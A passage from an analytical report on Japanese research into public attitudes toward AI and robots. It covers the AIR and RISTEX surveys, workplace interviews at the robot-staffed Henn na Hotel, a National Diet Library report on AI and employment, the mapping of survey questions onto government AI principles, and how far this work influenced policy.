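In 2015, 46% of the public wanted people to stay in charge of driving, with or without a machine's help, and 43% would let machines take the lead. The law has since moved towards the second view. In *社会的受容性の醸成に向けた取組に関する評価*, a February 2023 report for a government research programme, the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute described trials and early services across Japan and expected Level 4 driving to become legal shortly. It became legal that April, allowing vehicles to drive themselves under set conditions with no person standing by to take over. But most motorists in 2025 still did the driving themselves, with machines helping them to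 park, brake or stay in lane, which is closest to "humans take the lead", the most popular answer in 2015.

In 2015, 67% of respondents wanted people to do creative work alone or to lead it, using machines as tools. Generative AI can now produce a picture, a song or a story from a short written request. Ito and Katayose (2025), of Nomura Research Institute, noted that AI use in Japan had spread from searching to making images and video.

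Even so, most people were not using generative AI. The government's white paper on information and communications, which Tanibe cites, found that 26.7% of people in Japan had used it by 2024. Jiji Press put the share at 31%, with more than half of people under 40 using it but only 22% of those in their sixties. Both figures cover all purposes, so the share who use it for creative work must be smaller. Among the Tokyo respondents questioned by Yoneyama and colleagues, 27% saw a benefit in tools that generate images and video, little more than half the share who saw one in the evacuation system.

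Generative AI also fits the 2015 scale poorly. A person can type in an idea and choose among ten finished pictures, but the machine does all the drawing. Respondents could disagree about whether this is using a tool or leaving the work almost completely to a machine.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports that Japanese artists and other creators are concerned that the country's copyright law allows developers to train AI on protected works. The creative work scenario had no question about training machines on existing works.

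## What did the interviews add, and how was the work used in Japanese debate?

AIR's interviews showed how workplaces divide a job between people and machines. The questionnaire could not show this because it allowed only one answer for each area of life. The interviews also reached the Diet, Japan's parliament, through a report on AI and employment that the National Diet Library commissioned. There is less evidence that the surveys influenced policy. RISTEX compared their questions with a set of government principles, and Ema sat on several government councils, but neither fact shows that the findings changed a decision.

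### Interviews at work and oral histories

AIR expanded its interviews in a project that RISTEX funded from November 2016 to March 2020. In its final report, the group explained that studying only public controversies would miss how people adapt a technology as they use it. It interviewed people about medical AI, automated driving and programming education in fiscal 2016, and about farm AI and service robots in fiscal 2017. It then did fieldwork on care robots in 2018.

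AIR reported that it had studied at least ten people or organisations, as it had promised. It admitted that some of the fieldwork was never written up as a full paper and appeared only as examples in the Diet Library report. Readers therefore often get a conclusion without learning whom the researchers asked or how they chose them.

AIR began its oral histories in 2015. It interviewed Hideyuki Nakashima and two others who had lived through Japan's AI boom of the 1980s and 1990s. In 2019 it also interviewed members of AIUEO, a research group from that period. Each interview lasted two or three hours. The researchers transcribed it without summarising, added a footnote for every name and technical term, and asked the interviewee to check the text. This took so long that they could not do many interviews.

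The three interviewees cannot represent a generation of researchers, and memories change over thirty years. The most reliable material may be a record of a 1984 AIUEO discussion that AIR came across during the interviews, because the participants did not yet know how the boom would end.

### How a robot hotel divided its work

The best documented case is the Henn na Hotel (the name can be read as "strange hotel"), which opened in 2015 with robots in place of most visible staff. They checked guests in, stored and carried luggage, cleaned, and answered questions. Employees stepped in when a robot could not do a task.

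AIR visited the hotel and interviewed its manager. Ema explained in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots* (2018), a talk in English, that the hotel had wanted cleaning robots so that it could employ fewer cleaners. The robots worked well enough in the corridors. In the guest rooms, a single hair or some dust in a corner could bring a complaint, so people kept cleaning them, but the hotel still cut its staff by a third.

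The jobs that remained also changed. In AIR's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment*, the English version of the Diet Library report, Hirotaka Osawa and Ema noted that employees had to understand how the robots worked, instruct them without doing the task themselves, and judge the result. The whole building was free of steps and other barriers so that the robots could move around. Guests might also need to learn how to deal with robots. Osawa and Ema expected staff to do less "emotional labour", the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for work in which employees must manage their feelings to suit the customer, but warned that staff might also receive fewer smiles and thanks.

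On the survey's four-point scale, cleaning the corridors would be close to relying on machines almost completely, cleaning the rooms would be "only humans", and reception would fall in between, with machines in the lead and people supervising. A single answer for "hotel work" would average these tasks and describe none of them accurately. The questionnaire had no hotel scenario, but its scenarios combined tasks in the same way. The scale also could not record new tasks, such as instructing a robot, or the cost of adapting a building.

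Ema compared the hotel with a luxury *ryokan*, a traditional inn where staff serve dinner in the guest's room. The inn had installed a system to carry the dishes in the background, so that its employees could focus on the guests. At the robot hotel, machines dealt with the guests while employees worked in the background. Two managers could thus rely on machines to a similar degree but for very different purposes.

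A manager's account has limits. He told AIR that the hotel would suit guests who wanted privacy, and AIR's Japanese article about the visit, *「変なホテル」訪問* (2016), lists "service that does not interfere" among the values by which the hotel redefined its business. But the robots disturbed some guests. Sayori Kodama reports in *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* that four years after opening, the hotel had withdrawn about half of its roughly 243 robots. One complaint was that a robot responded to guests' snoring by talking to them in the middle of the night. Interviews with guests might have uncovered such problems earlier. AIR had, however, called the hotel a "constantly changing" workplace, and the later withdrawals are more consistent with that description than with the manager's hopes.

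In dairy farming, the company Farmnote sells a sensor that a cow wears on its neck, and software that alerts the farmer to signs of illness or readiness to breed. A related program displays the farm's finances. When Ema interviewed users in July 2017, some said that even people without much experience could suggest improvements because the figures were visible. The technology changed who had a say in running the farm, an effect that a question about handing over tasks would not capture.

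### The report for the Diet

The National Diet Library's research bureau commissioned the report in fiscal 2017 and published it in Japanese in March 2018. Members of AIR chaired the project, and 23 people wrote the report. A seminar for Diet members and parliamentary staff covered the findings in May 2018. AIR produced the English version that year and took responsibility for the translation.

The report covers eight fields of work. Four of them (health care, elder care, art and design, and transport) overlap with the survey's scenarios, and a separate column deals with military uses abroad. Child care, life decisions and disaster prevention have no chapters of their own. The overlapping topics don't match closely, because the survey's health scenario was about diet and sleep, while the report's chapter is about doctors.

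In the introduction, AIR discussed two widely quoted estimates that machines could replace 47% of jobs in the United States and 49% in Japan. It argued that "substitution of tasks" described the short-term effect of AI and robots better than "replacement of jobs". The corridors and guest rooms of the robot hotel illustrate this well. But the hotel also cut its staff by a third, which Ema acknowledged in her talk was a loss of employment. If machines take over enough tasks, an employer needs fewer people even if no occupation disappears. AIR's argument therefore corrects forecasts that treat a job as a single unit, but it gives less reason to think that the number of jobs won't fall.

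Any influence on legislation is hard to detect because the library's rules require its reports to be as objective and nonpartisan as possible and forbid them to support a particular policy. This report therefore contained no proposal that a later law could be seen to adopt. Legislators were certainly offered the interview findings directly. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) also lists the report, under its *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* (2018), but the library's bureau is an associate member of EPTA, so the listing is weak evidence of how many people abroad read the report.

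### Matching the survey to government principles

In 2016 Japan's communications ministry proposed eight principles for AI research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Its draft guidelines of July 2017 added a ninth, collaboration. In its 2019 report on the repeat surveys, RISTEX matched questions from the survey to each of the original eight, though some fit their principle better than others.

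| Principle | What it requires | Questions matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Humans can control AI systems | Will even developers find the technology hard to control? Will harm spread worldwide? Does it hide unforeseeable dangers? |
| Transparency | People can explain and verify how AI systems operate | Is information technology advancing too fast for people to keep up? |
| Ethics | Developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Can researchers prevent misuse? How ethical are researchers and companies? When should society consider ethical, legal and social implications? |

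The first controllability question fits its principle closely, although it measures public worry rather than whether developers keep control. The question on unforeseeable dangers fits less well, since a danger may be unforeseen and still easy to stop. RISTEX seems to have been undecided about how to classify that question, because it listed it under controllability in its overview and under safety above the chart of the results.

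The transparency question measures something other than transparency. People may find a slow technology as hard to follow as a fast one if its workings are hidden. Better questions in the survey asked whether respondents wanted to know if a recommendation about products, health or savings came from a person or a machine. But RISTEX put those under user assistance, the principle that systems should support users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.

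None of the ethics questions mentions dignity or autonomy. They record whether researchers and companies have a good reputation, but a respondent could think highly of a company's ethics while using a product that gives its users little choice.

The coverage was also uneven. RISTEX matched 14 questions to accountability but only one each to transparency and privacy. The privacy item was one of the reasons respondents could give for their choice in a scenario, so someone who cared about privacy but had a more pressing reason might not have ticked it.

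These faults are understandable, because AIR and RISTEX wrote the questions in 2015, before the guidelines existed, and RISTEX later sorted the answers under new headings. This let officials look up public attitudes by principle, but it is not evidence that the survey helped shape the principles.

### Public dialogue and later interviews

AIR had presented its survey as groundwork for discussion among different groups. On 16 September 2017, it held such a discussion with RISTEX at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo. The partners included JSAI, the Robotics Society of Japan and an association for applied philosophy, and about 70 people took part. Ema described the event in *Governing AI in Society* (2018).

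Participants used a prototype web system that AIR had built to display the course of a discussion. Groups talking at the same time could see one another's arguments, which was meant to prompt new points of view. People had to enter the discussion by hand, which proved to be a practical problem in the trial. AIR added speech recognition the next year and tried it with groups of about 20.

AIR wrote in its final report to RISTEX that participants at its events had valued seeing other lines of argument. It had also planned to measure whether the project made people more aware of differing values, but did not manage to. It is therefore unknown whether an afternoon event like these narrows the differences the survey found between specialists and the public. People who volunteer for a debate about AI are also unlikely to resemble the survey's public sample.

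Ema has continued the workplace interviews through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that France and Canada launched. Since fiscal 2021, students on its Japanese team have interviewed companies and local governments that use or supply AI. For the 2023 round, GPAI (2024) lists 29 students and 28 AI applications in 12 sectors. Ema managed the project.

The 2024 round covered 34 cases in 11 industries. According to Tokyo College's *GPAI Future of Work* (2025), the team classed 18 systems as "digital coworkers", which support a person's thinking and decisions, and 15 as "servant proxies", which take over mental work in services. Some systems fell into more than one category. The first group resembles "humans take the lead" on the 2015 scale. The students chose which organisations to approach, and Ema suggested that they may have favoured the kinds of AI that feature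 in the news, so the counts do not measure how common each kind is in Japanese workplaces.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why organisations adopted AI. Masayo Fujimoto of Doshisha University, who supervised some of the students, saw a shift over four years. The first users were pioneering companies and public agencies. In 2022 and 2023 more employers turned to AI because they lacked workers or wanted to preserve the knowledge of experienced staff before they retired. By 2024 companies had divided into those that studied the ethics and risks themselves and those that left these to their AI suppliers. In the 2023 round, Fujimoto also noticed that some local governments had begun using AI because of subsidies, and worried about the cost of maintenance once the subsidies ended.

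As at the robot hotel, the interviewee was not always the person whose work had changed. For a 2023 case about an application that conducts job interviews, the students spoke to the president of the company that provided it. A recruiter or a rejected applicant might have described the application differently.

### Advisory roles and evidence of influence

Few researchers have had better access to Japanese AI policy than Ema. Ema's CV includes these appointments:

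| Body | Her membership |
|---|---|
| Communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, which issued the draft guidelines of 2017 | 2016 |
| Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society | 2016–2017 |
| Council behind the 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* | from 2018 |
| AI Strategy Council | from its launch in May 2023 |

The Cabinet Office board invited public comments from 7 to 31 July 2016 and received 110, on subjects ranging from night-time help for people with dementia to self-driving cars for people in remote areas. In its summary, the board cautioned that the comments came from volunteers and did not reflect the views of the whole population. AIR's public sample was more than four times as large and balanced by age and sex, so it could have provided a useful comparison. Ema attended the board's meeting on 6 September 2016, which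 had the comments on its agenda, and its January 2017 meeting, which considered a draft of the final report. She may have mentioned her findings at either, but her presence does not show that they affected the board's conclusions.

The same caution applies to the other councils. A government may appoint a scholar for her general expertise or her contacts, and Ema had plenty of both. A council paper that cited the surveys for a particular point, or a draft that changed after members discussed them, would be stronger evidence of influence. AIR's account to RISTEX of its policy contributions includes neither. It lists the Diet briefing, a proposal for classifying medical AI and planned input to international organisations, but none of the councils on which Ema sat. The surveys may still have influenced those councils, since members can pass on ideas without citing a source.

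Personal connections are easier to document. Yuko Harayama, who chaired the Cabinet Office board, later co-chaired GPAI's working group on the future of work and oversaw the Japanese interviews that Ema managed.

Scholars seem to have cited the Diet Library report more widely than the surveys. AIR noted that the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada had referred to it in a 2019 publication on AI policy in East Asia. James Wright also cites it in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), an article whose subtitle includes the charge of "ethics-washing", or using ethical principles as a substitute for regulation. His bibliography contains several other works by Ema and the main government documents on AI ethics, but none of the three survey papers from 2016. RISTEX cites two of them in its 2019 report, but it was a partner in the surveys, not an independent reader. Arai's 2018 study apparently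 made more substantial use of the data.
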